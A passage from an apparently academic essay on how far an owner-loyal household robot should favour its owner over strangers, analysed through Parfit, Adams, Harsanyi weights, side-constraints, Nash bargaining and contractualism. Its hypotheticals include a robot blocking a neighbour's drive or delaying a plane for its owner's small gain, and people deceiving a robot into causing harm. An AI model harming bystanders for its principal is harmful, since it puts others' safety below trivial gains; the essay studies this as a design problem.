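The threshold is 35, so Robbie should hold back if it expects at least 34 other robots to do the same. Harriet would always gain 1 unit if Robbie alone stopped holding back, so the revision has to require restraint instead of relying on each robot's loyalty. No fixed weight matches this rule, because Robbie would need a weight above 3 when fewer than 34 others hold back and below 3 when at least 34 do.

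Parfit adds that when people can communicate, they should make the change even by the standards of common-sense morality. A parent does best for her child by promising to give it no priority, on condition that every other parent promises the same. A completely loyal Robbie has the same reason to make such an agreement with Omar's robot, because the agreement takes Harriet from −2 to 0. But once Omar's robot has committed itself, Robbie can gain Harriet another unit by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it or set weights that owners can't later change.

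Parfit makes an exception for love. He imagines two parents, each with four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Loving parents may find it impossible to let their own child die, so they save two children when they could have saved six. Parfit accepts this because it is better on the whole that parents love their children. He finds such an exception less plausible for other relationships, such as a government's towards its citizens. The exception would be harder still to justify for Robbie, which can serve Harriet without loving her.

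### Replies from defenders of partiality

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, objects that the argument applies only if everyone loses when everyone is partial. He thinks this is rare among the cases where people most want to be partial. More often, some people's children or clients do better and others do worse.

The same is true of robots. If Robbie is more capable and finds four chances to block Omar's drive for every one that Omar's robot finds, general partiality leaves Harriet at 4 − 3 = 1 and Omar at 1 − 12 = −11. Harriet no longer has a selfish reason to accept a low weight. People without robots are even worse off. If each robot can gain its owner 1 by taking 3 from somebody who has no robot, every owner gains and will vote for a high weight. Agreement among owners can therefore protect them from one another's robots without protecting anyone else. Parfit recognises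 this limit, so he does not use the argument to defend complete impartiality.

Adams also doubts that a partial morality fails by its own standards when it leads to bad results. He contrasts doing the best for one's current patient with trying to get the best treatment for all one's patients over a career. A doctor committed to her current patient may give him the care he needs even if this costs her the money for equipment that would help later patients more. One could likewise think Robbie owes Harriet loyalty in each decision, however things turn out. But most owners buy a robot for what it will do for them, so they have little reason to value loyalty that leaves them at −2.

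Adams also questions why it should matter what would happen if everyone followed a moral theory perfectly, since nobody expects them to. This point is much less reassuring for robots, because their manufacturer does expect them all to act on the weight. Adams allows that it might be a serious criticism of a moral code that publicly adopting it would have worse results, judged by the concerns behind the code. Choosing the weight for a product line is close to publicly adopting a code.

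According to Adams, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik argued that common-sense morality already contains Parfit's revision, and Parfit agreed. In one of Parfit's examples, poor fishermen each catch more to feed their own children, until the fish run out and all the children go hungry. Ordinary morality already requires them to agree on a limit and forbids anyone to keep overfishing while the others hold back. This may be an adequate defence of common-sense morality, but it doesn't help a robot whose only instruction is to maximise a weighted sum, because the sum includes no rule against free riding. The designer has to lower the owner's weight or add the rule.

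Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, considers how to add the revision to a theory much like Robbie's. That theory requires each agent to bring about the best outcome, but which outcome is best differs between agents. Because this is its only requirement, Hammerton puts the revision into the ranking of outcomes, so that each agent ranks the outcome in which everyone cooperates above any in which they don't.

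With an owner weight of 5, Robbie gives a score of 5 − 3 = 2 to blocking Omar's drive while Omar's robot holds back, and a score of 0 to mutual restraint. To match Hammerton's ranking, Robbie would have to give mutual restraint a bonus of more than 2. That bonus doesn't come from Harriet's utility or Omar's, so Robbie would no longer be maximising a weighted sum of people's preferences. Lowering the weight to 2 produces the same restraint within Harsanyi's framework, but it also makes Robbie more likely to leave for Somalia.

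### Partial service as a division of labour

It can also work well for everyone to be partial. In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), Goodin argues that special duties, such as those towards fellow citizens, are a way of assigning general duties to particular agents. Everyone has a claim to help, and people get help more reliably if somebody in particular is responsible for each of them. The special duties have no moral force of their own, so more important general considerations can override them.

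This argument could apply to household robots, because Robbie knows where Harriet keeps things and what she likes. Suppose each person's first five hours of help in a week are worth 4 units an hour and each further hour is worth 0.5. Each robot has ten hours a week, and an hour spent helping anyone other than its owner does 80% as much good. If every robot serves its owner, each person gets 22.5 units. If every robot serves a neighbour instead, each person gets 18. An impartial planner would therefore assign each robot to its owner.

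But a robot that gave Harriet a weight of 1 would make the same choice without being told to favour anyone, because once the neighbours have their own robots, Robbie can add only 0.4 units an hour next door, compared with at least 0.5 at home. The division of labour explains why an impartial robot would often behave like a loyal one, but it does not by itself justify counting Harriet more than once.

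The result also depends on everyone having a robot. If one neighbour has none, an impartial planner would have Robbie give Harriet the first five hours and spend the other five next door, where each hour is worth 3.2 units. Robbie will do this at any weight *w* between 0.8 and 6.4, but at a higher weight it stays at home to do jobs Harriet hardly cares about. If the neighbour is so ill that an hour of Robbie's help is worth 40 units, the planner would send Robbie there before it does anything for Harriet, but Robbie will go only if *w* is below 10.

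Partial service is therefore efficient when everyone has a capable agent that knows its owner's needs better than others do, no one else's needs are far more urgent, and the service doesn't harm other people. Blocking Omar's drive fails the last condition, because it inconveniences him just as much however well the AI knows Harriet.

An impartial designer might still want a weight above 1 on the owner if robots overestimate how much they can help strangers. If Robbie's estimates are three times too high, a weight of 3 cancels the error. But the same weight applies when Robbie considers harming someone, and its estimate of the harm may be accurate.

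### When impartial robots would stay at home

An impartial robot also has less reason to leave home if others are already helping. Russell makes this point when he says that robots would coordinate instead of all going to Somalia. Parfit similarly claims that nobody has a moral reason to join a group of helpers that is already so large that some of them could have stayed away without reducing the benefit.

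The benefit of each additional helper usually declines gradually. Suppose the first robot to reach a famine does 3,000 units of good in an evening, the second adds 1,500, and the *k*th adds 3,000/*k*. Each robot could instead cook its owner's dinner, which is worth 3 units to her.

| Robots already there | Good done by one more | At *w* = 1 | At *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | Leaves | Leaves |
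| 100 | 30 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 500 | 6 | Leaves | Stays |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | Stays | Stays |

Impartial robots keep leaving until about 1,000 have gone. If a million robots take turns, Harriet makes her own dinner about once every three years. They could do even better by sending the robots whose owners would miss them least.

Impartiality works badly without coordination. If each of the million robots assumes that it will be the only helper, all of them leave. They do about 43,000 units of good at the famine, but their owners lose dinners worth 3 million units. If only 1,000 robots had gone, they would have done about 22,000 units of good, and their owners would have lost 3,000. Raising the owner weight is a poor remedy, because every robot still leaves until *w* reaches 1,000, and then none do. If the robots cannot communicate but know their number, each can instead leave with a probability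 of 1 in 1,000.

Coordination also changes the lowest weight at which people will buy a robot. In the earlier example, Harriet would pay $12 a day only if Robbie was at home on at least 60% of days. With *N* robots taking turns, each is away on a fraction 1,000/(*wN*) of evenings, capped at 1. To keep this fraction at or below 40%, *w* must be at least 2,500/*N*.

| Robots in the world | Lowest weight that keeps each at home 60% of the time |
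|---|---|
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 or more | 1 |

The Somalia problem is therefore worst for the first robots on the market. A designer might need to give the owner a weight of 25 to sell those. Keeping that weight once millions of people own robots would let the robots do a lot of harm to others, even though an impartial robot would by then seldom leave home. The problem eases as robots spread only if the value of extra help falls quickly. If the millionth robot could still save a life, impartial robots would keep leaving, however well they coordinated.

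### One owner with several AIs

Harriet might also use several AIs that are loyal to different companies. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who consults several AIs, none of which fully shares her aims. They assume that a weighted combination of the AIs' utility functions, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own.

Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers all want patients to recover, but each favours a different company's drugs. If every relevant company has an adviser that favours it, averaging the advisers' utilities cancels these biases, and the average matches the doctor's aims. If all the advisers favoured the same company, no average of their utilities would remove the bias.

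In the simplest version, the providers fix how their AIs will converse, then the user tests each AI and chooses the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, meaning no provider can do better by changing only its own AI, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI. They also tested the assumption by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt and then under up to 100 rewordings of it. A weighted combination of the reworded versions matched the original judgments substantially better than any single version.

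These AIs only give information and the user decides what to do with it, so the theorem doesn't cover robots that block drives on their own initiative. It also measures success by the user's utility. If Harriet doesn't care about Omar, competition between her advisers may only make her better at getting what she wants in ways that harm him.

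## Rules that replace or limit a fixed weight

A single fixed weight determines both how much Robbie may harm other people for Harriet's sake and how much help it may withhold from them. A designer can set these two limits separately, but under Harsanyi's theorem, an AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum with fixed weights must break at least one of his premises. The table compares four rules that a designer could use instead.

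| Rule | Does it stop Robbie harming others for small gains? | Does it protect Harriet's ordinary needs? | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high owner weight, with a ban on certain harms | Yes, for the harms on the list | Yes, up to the weight | Continuity or independence |
| One weight for harm and another for withheld help | Yes | Yes, up to the second weight | Unanimity, and a single ranking of outcomes |
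| A guaranteed share of Robbie's time | Not by itself | Yes, up to her share | Unanimity |
| Asymmetric Nash bargaining | Depends on what strangers get without a deal | Yes, if Robbie bargains afresh each time | Independence |

### Banning certain harms

A *constraint* is a limit that no gain in the sum can override. If Robbie's owner has a weight of 2,000 but Robbie is banned from tampering with aircraft, the robot leaves the secretary-general's plane alone and stays home to cook. Robert Nozick called such limits side-constraints. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, contrasts them with a goal of avoiding an act, which other goals can outweigh.

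The designer has to list the banned harms. If the list covers every loss to somebody else, Robbie can't take the last loaf on the shelf. If the list is short, Robbie will do anything it leaves out whenever the loss to others is less than 2,000 times Harriet's gain, so a high weight makes each omission more dangerous. The ban also doesn't help the man with the heart attack, because Robbie doesn't harm him by walking past. His stake was 1,000 times Harriet's, so Robbie still takes the ice cream home instead of helping him. The designer would have to add a duty to rescue people.

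Small risks are harder to handle. If driving to the shop has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian, a ban on any risk of killing means Robbie can never drive. Such a ban breaks the continuity axiom. It can also break unanimity, because Robbie would refuse to give people a vaccine that all of them want if it had any chance of killing one of them. Nozick's principle avoids the unanimity problem by letting people consent to the risk, but babies can't consent.

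The designer could have Robbie ignore risks below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. Suppose that speeding across town to fetch Harriet's theatre tickets carries a risk of 1.5 in a million. Robbie isn't allowed to speed, but it is allowed to toss a coin and speed only if the coin lands heads, which has a risk of 0.75 in a million. Robbie therefore ranks staying at home above speeding, but ranks a coin toss between the two above staying at home, which violates the independence axiom. Robbie could also repeat the coin toss every night, and the total risk would soon exceed the threshold.

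Portmore describes a constraint that varies with the risk. An agent may take a probability *n* of killing an innocent person only to save at least *n* × 1,000 lives. In his example, spinning a wheel is certain to save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing a bystander. The constraint forbids spinning it, because a 50% chance requires saving at least 500 lives. Harriet's groceries don't save lives, so Robbie would also need a way to convert smaller benefits into fractions of a life. If a life is worth 100,000 units, a 1 in 100 million risk is acceptable for a trip that gains at least 1 unit, about the value of a dinner. This is sensible, but the constraint has become a weight on harm, because Robbie now behaves as if each death it might cause counted 1,000 times.

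An absolute constraint also has the odd consequence that Robbie may not delay one plane even to stop two other robots from each delaying a similar one. Scheffler, in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), asks how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would reduce the total number of such acts. The philosopher Philippa Foot had replied that we can't meaningfully call the result of an unjust act a better state of affairs. Scheffler answers that the puzzle remains, because we can count violations without ranking states of affairs.

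A robot's designer has a more practical reason to keep the constraint. If Robbie may do harm to prevent worse harm, anyone who convinces it that worse harm is coming can get it to delay a plane. But this reason depends on how often people would deceive Robbie, so it does not support the constraint when Robbie could be sure of the facts.

### One weight for harm and another for withheld help

The designer could instead give Harriet a weight of 2 when serving her would harm somebody, and a weight of 1,000 when it would only leave somebody without help. Robbie would then leave the plane alone, because the passengers' loss is 600 times her gain. In the earlier dinner test, the strangers would miss out on 1,500 times her gain, so the second weight would have to exceed 1,500 for Robbie to stay home. Weights of 2 and 2,000 would therefore work in both cases, which no single weight could, but Robbie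 would still walk past the man with the heart attack.

Robbie's choices now depend on the starting point, which is a problem. Omar has a ladder that is worth 10 units to him and would be worth 1 to Harriet. With weights of 2 and 1,000, Robbie decides as follows.

| Where the ladder is | What Robbie considers | Harriet's stake, weighted | Omar's stake | What Robbie does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's shed | Taking it for Harriet | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10 | Leaves it with Omar |
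| Harriet's garage | Returning it to Omar | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 10 | Leaves it with Harriet |

Robbie won't take 10 from Omar to give Harriet 1. But if Harriet already has that 1, Robbie won't take it back to restore Omar's 10, so no single ranking of the two outcomes fits both choices.

Harriet can exploit this by carrying the ladder home herself before she switches Robbie on, or by sending a machine with weaker limits on harming others to fetch it. Robbie will then leave the ladder in her garage. The designer could prevent this by measuring harm from what people are entitled to instead of what they currently have. Keeping Omar's ladder would then count as harming him, and Robbie would return it.

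But the designer now needs a theory of who is entitled to what, and people's utility functions don't provide one. The law settles who is entitled to a ladder. It is less clear whether Omar is entitled to a quiet street, or to Robbie's continued help if Robbie has watered his garden every evening for a year. If stopping counts as harm, Robbie will stop only if Omar loses less than twice what Harriet gains, but if it counts as withholding help, the limit is 1,000 times her gain. Robbie's decision can therefore depend far more on this classification than on any estimate of how much Omar cares about his garden.

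The rule can also override what everyone wants. For a given starting point, weights of 2 and 1,000 amount to maximising

$$1{,}000 \times \text{Harriet's gain} + \text{others' gains} - 500 \times \text{others' losses}.$$

Omar would like Robbie to try to mend his boiler. The attempt has a 90% chance of gaining him 10 units and a 10% chance of losing him 1, and Harriet doesn't mind either way. It scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 × 1 = −41, so Robbie refuses. The designer could instead have Robbie penalize only expected losses to Omar. Robbie would then try the repair, but this penalty breaks the independence axiom, as the penalty on unequal expected utilities did.

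Two fixed weights also make the help Harriet gets depend on events elsewhere, which was Mulgan's objection to a constant multiplier. In his version, the multiplier rises with the size of the agent's sacrifice. In his example, each of the first 10 units she gives up counts double and each further unit counts five times. She must then sacrifice 10 units to do 25 units of good, because her loss counts as only 20. But she may refuse to sacrifice 17 units to do 50 units of good, because that loss counts as 20 + 35 = 55. No constant multiplier gives both results, because it would have to be below 2.5 to require the smaller sacrifice and more than 2.9 to excuse the larger one.

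This would make the amount of help Harriet gets from Robbie vary less. The table compares the earlier results for a fixed owner weight of 5 with results for a rising weight. The rising weight is chosen so that when the value of Robbie's help to others changes tenfold, the value to Harriet of the last hour she keeps only doubles or halves.

| Value of an hour to other people | Her hours with a fixed weight of 5 | Her hours with a rising weight |
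|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99 | 19 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |

Harriet still gets less help in an emergency, but she gets some. This rule also breaks unanimity. With Mulgan's figures, a certain loss of 10 units to Harriet counts as 20, while a 50% chance of losing 18 counts as half of (20 + 40), or 30. Robbie therefore chooses the certain loss, although Harriet would prefer the gamble, in which she loses only 9 on average, and nobody else is affected. The rising multiplier also doesn't distinguish harm from withheld help, so it needs a separate limit on harm.

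### A guaranteed share of Robbie's time

A designer who wants to protect Harriet's ordinary needs may find it simpler to guarantee her some of Robbie's time. Suppose she gets 20 hours out of every 100, and Robbie spends the other 80 wherever they do the most good, counting everybody equally. When each hour was worth the same, no fixed weight made Robbie prefer this division to every other. If an hour is worth 1 to Harriet and 50 to other people, they lose 50 units for each unit she gains. She still gets her 20 hours if an hour becomes worth 5,000 to other people, who then lose 5,000 units for each unit she gains.

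A very high weight could protect Harriet's time equally well, but it would also affect what Robbie may do to other people. With a time share, Robbie can still count everybody equally whenever its actions might harm someone, even during Harriet's hours, and so leave the plane alone. The designer has to add this rule explicitly, because promising Harriet 20 hours does not limit how Robbie uses them.

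Giving Harriet a rigid share of Robbie's hours wastes time when her need for help varies. Suppose she spends one week with her sister, when Robbie's help is worth nothing to her, and has flu the next, when each hour is worth 3 units. If Robbie has 100 hours each week and gives her 20 of them, she gains 60 units over the two weeks. If Robbie instead gave her no hours in the first week and 30 in the second, she would gain 90 units and other people would get ten more hours. Everyone would prefer this, so the rigid rule violates unanimity.

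Letting Harriet save or lend her hours would fix this case. It would also let Robbie leave during her time to save someone's life and make up the time the next day. But the designer would need to set terms for these loans, such as how many hours Harriet should get back for one she gives up at short notice. Bargaining theory offers a way to do this.

### Dividing the gains by Nash bargaining

*Asymmetric Nash bargaining* takes each party's gain over a fallback, which is what that party gets without an agreement, and raises it to an exponent that represents the party's bargaining power. It then chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the results. John Nash proposed the version with equal exponents.

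In the 100-hour example, let *x* be Harriet's hours, *v* the value of an hour to everyone else, and *a* her bargaining power. We treat everyone else as a single party with bargaining power 1 − *a*. If neither side gets any of Robbie's time without an agreement, Robbie maximises

$$x^{a}\,[v(100 - x)]^{1-a}.$$

Taking logarithms doesn't change which *x* is best, and turns the product into *a* ln *x* + (1 − *a*) ln(100 − *x*) plus a constant that contains *v*. This is highest when

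$$\frac{a}{x} = \frac{1-a}{100-x}, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 100a.$$

If *a* is 0.2, Harriet gets 20 hours, whether an hour elsewhere is worth 5, 50 or 5,000. Multiplying her utilities or everyone else's by ten multiplies the whole product by a constant, which doesn't change the division of hours, so the designer doesn't need a common scale. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) lists this invariance among Nash's axioms. It also lists the requirement to treat the parties alike regardless of their order, which no longer holds when bargaining powers are unequal.

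We can work out which owner weight would support the same division. A small change raises the logarithm of the product if *a* times the proportional rise in Harriet's gain exceeds 1 − *a* times the proportional fall in everyone else's. This is the same test as a weighted sum with

$$w = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{\text{everyone else's gain}}{\text{Harriet's gain}}.$$

With *a* at 0.2 and *v* at 50, the others gain 80 × 50 = 4,000 and Harriet gains 20, so *w* is 0.25 × 200 = 50. If *v* is 5,000, *w* is 5,000. In this example *w* always equals *v*, so it changes whenever other people's needs change. Even at that weight, a sum would not single out 20 hours, whereas the product does.

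The same feature makes Robbie ignore urgency. Suppose Harriet and two strangers bargain separately with equal power, and each values every hour equally. Each gets a third of Robbie's time, even if one stranger needs it to stay alive and the other wants a hedge trimmed. With equal power, Harriet's share also shrinks as the number of parties grows. If she bargains separately with 499 strangers, she gets 12 minutes. To prevent this, the designer has to fix her power in advance.

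Nash bargaining may also favour people who are better able to take risks. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers two people dividing a pie, one neutral about risk and the other with utility equal to the square root of their share. Nash bargaining gives the risk-neutral person two-thirds. A rival rule, which gives both people the same fraction of their maximum possible utility, reduces that share to about 62%. The paper also explains that when two sides take turns making offers, the more patient side has more bargaining power. A designer who set *a* by predicting how real negotiations would go would therefore give less to hungry people than to Harriet, who can wait.

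### Who decides what strangers get without a deal

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If Robbie would stand idle without an agreement, Harriet gets 20 hours. If she would keep 10 hours regardless, the two sides divide only the other 90, and she gets 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28. If she could have Robbie work for her all the time, her fallback is 100 hours, and she keeps all 100 because the strangers have nothing to offer her. Since she owns Robbie, this fallback may be the most realistic.

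The fallback also determines whether the rule prevents servility. Suppose the passengers' fallback is that their plane leaves on time. Delaying it makes them worse off than they would be without a deal, so Robbie can't choose the delay unless they also get something that makes up for the loss. This is more flexible than an absolute ban, but a single passenger who is hard to compensate could block a plan that everyone else wants. If the designer instead assumes that Robbie will delay the plane unless there is a deal, the passengers would have to bargain for a punctual flight.

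The fallback matters more as Harriet's bargaining power grows. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses bargains between humans and AI systems. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the agreement approaches the best one for the AI that leaves humans no worse off than their fallback. The same mathematics applies to Harriet and the strangers. If she has nearly all the power, they get little more than the designer assumed they would have without her.

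*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses Nash's solution as the benchmark for AI systems that propose divisions in supply contracts, legal disputes and diplomacy. The parties in those cases can reject a proposal, so each has some say over its own fallback. The people in Somalia can't reject Robbie's plans, so the designer has to choose their fallback, and this choice can favour Harriet as much as a high owner weight would.

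### Bargaining over chances

Nash bargaining breaks the independence axiom when Robbie applies it to people's expected gains. Suppose Harriet is one of two patients who need the same kidney, as in Diamond's example. Giving the kidney to either patient outright leaves the other with no gain, so the Nash product is zero. A lottery that gives it to Harriet with probability *p* scores *p<sup>a</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>1−*a*</sup>, where *a* is her bargaining power. This score is highest when *p* equals *a*, so a bargaining power of 0.8 gives her an 80% chance of the kidney. A weighted sum would give her the kidney every time, even at a weight of 1.01. Many people will prefer the lottery, but ranking it above both of its possible results violates independence.

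Robbie could instead calculate the product for each outcome and then average the products. This satisfies the expected-utility axioms but can break unanimity. In the power cut, the generator always leaves one household with nothing, so its average product is zero. Repairing the cable might help both households, so Robbie does that, even though both prefer the generator.

The timing of Robbie's bargain also matters. Suppose an hour spent helping outsiders is worth 2 in a quiet month and 200 in a famine month, while an hour at home is always worth 1 to Harriet. The two kinds of month are equally likely, Robbie has 100 hours a month, and *a* is 0.2.

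| When Robbie bargains | Harriet's hours in a quiet month | Her hours in a famine | Her average gain | Others' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately each month | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8,080 |
| Once, before knowing which month it is | 100 | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |

Everyone expects to do better if Robbie bargains once, in advance, so bargaining separately each month violates unanimity. But the advance plan leaves Harriet with nothing for a whole month of famine. The formula gives *w* = 0.25 × 10,000/50 = 50, and with that fixed weight Robbie would follow the same plan, staying home in quiet months and leaving in a famine. So Nash bargaining protects Harriet's needs every month only if Robbie bargains again each month and passes up plans that everyone would have preferred beforehand.

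### Standards for an AI's role

Each of these rules still starts from people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should start elsewhere, and that an AI serving many people should not maximise a sum of their preferences. In their view, people may have no settled preference between some options, and comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral judgment that utility theory can't supply. They also argue that finding the best plan for everyone would take an impossible amount of computation, that no company or government has an incentive to build a completely impartial AI, and that an AI powerful enough to plan for everybody would dangerously concentrate power.

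Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a personal assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it doesn't know what its user wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It mainly serves its user but may refuse to harm others on the user's behalf, which they call a "circumscribed" promotion of the user's interests.

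A household robot built this way would cook for Harriet because that is its job, and would not interfere with planes because a good assistant doesn't sabotage other people's travel. A robot bought by a famine charity would go to Somalia because that is its job. Neither would need an owner weight to make these decisions. The law of agency works somewhat like this. As *AI Agents and the Law* explains, an agent may not profit from the authority its principal has given it, a duty that comes from their relationship and not from comparing the agent's gains with the principal's.

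Companies already face the question of whom an AI agent serves. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that phone other people on a user's behalf, to dispute bills or book restaurants. Most AI agents are trained and tested on the assumption that they serve the person they are talking to. But an agent negotiating a bill has to be loyal to a user who isn't on the call, even when the person on the call asks it for help.

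Other researchers have tried to turn agreement between people into a procedure a machine can follow. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, design one for home robots. It follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which permits an act if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The robot compares one person's reasons with another's without adding them up, so the number of people on each side makes no difference. Portmore illustrates the thinking behind this with a case in which he gives Juan a severe headache to spare five people a mild one. None of the five would have suffered as much as Juan does.

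In the earlier test, each passenger would lose 2 units from the delay and Harriet would gain 1, so any passenger's objection is stronger than her reason and Robbie does not delay the plane. But if each passenger lost only 0.9, her reason would be the strongest, and Robbie could delay the plane no matter how many passengers were aboard.

In the dinner example, each stranger would gain 3 from Robbie's visit and Harriet would lose 1, so Robbie should go if we compare reasons for that evening alone. But Marcos-Vidal and colleagues require reasons that apply to anyone in a similar position. Under a general principle that household robots must leave whenever somebody needs them more, an owner could lose 365 dinners a year, a greater burden than the 3 units each stranger would miss. Harriet could therefore reject that principle, but not one that requires Robbie to leave to save a life. This is close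 to what many people would want from Robbie, though it depends on comparing Harriet's losses over a whole year with each stranger's loss of a single visit.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) instead models contractualism as maximising the welfare of whoever is worst off. Robbie would then leave Harriet whenever it could help someone worse off than her, however small the benefit. Two designers who both wanted a contractualist robot could therefore build very different machines.

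### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist can accept role standards as a way of getting good results. If robots estimate distant needs badly, people may be better off with robots that follow a good assistant's rules than with robots that try to maximise a sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish an AI's decision procedure from the standard for judging its results, and acknowledge that one might justify their proposal by its consequences. They would rather base it on fair agreement, because they doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

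For a consequentialist, the harder question is how to write the standards. The negotiators have to decide how badly a stranger must need help before a household robot should leave its owner. If they decide that it should leave to save a life but not to save somebody a meal, they have compared Harriet's interests with a stranger's. If their comparisons are inconsistent, they could repeat Robbie's mistake of using one weight on Monday and another on Tuesday, and leave other people worse off without benefiting Harriet.

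Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some such comparisons, for instance that one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But they claim that people can agree on standards for one kind of machine more easily than on how to rank every outcome. This is plausible for household robots, since people already have expectations of human cooks and carers. It is less helpful for a robot that can save thousands of people in an evening, because no human assistant has ever had that choice.

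A sum also counts people who can't take part in a negotiation. For them, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Somebody then has to judge what people in Somalia would accept. If the imagined negotiation is a bargain, the answer again depends on what they would have without a deal.

The two approaches may be closer in practice than in theory. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also want AI systems to follow agreements that people would reach, and use Nash's product as one way to define the ideal agreement. Since calculating that ideal usually takes too many resources, they propose that an AI choose between less demanding methods according to how much accuracy each decision needs. It might simulate a negotiation for an unusual case and follow a simple rule for a routine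 one.

In another method, Levine and colleagues store the weights that people would agree to place on one another's welfare and use them to calculate expected utility. They suggest equal weights as a reasonable default, with other weights for systems whose function calls for them. A household robot, for example, could give its owner extra weight. Harriet and her neighbours would then have a reason to renegotiate that weight when Robbie learned to do something new.
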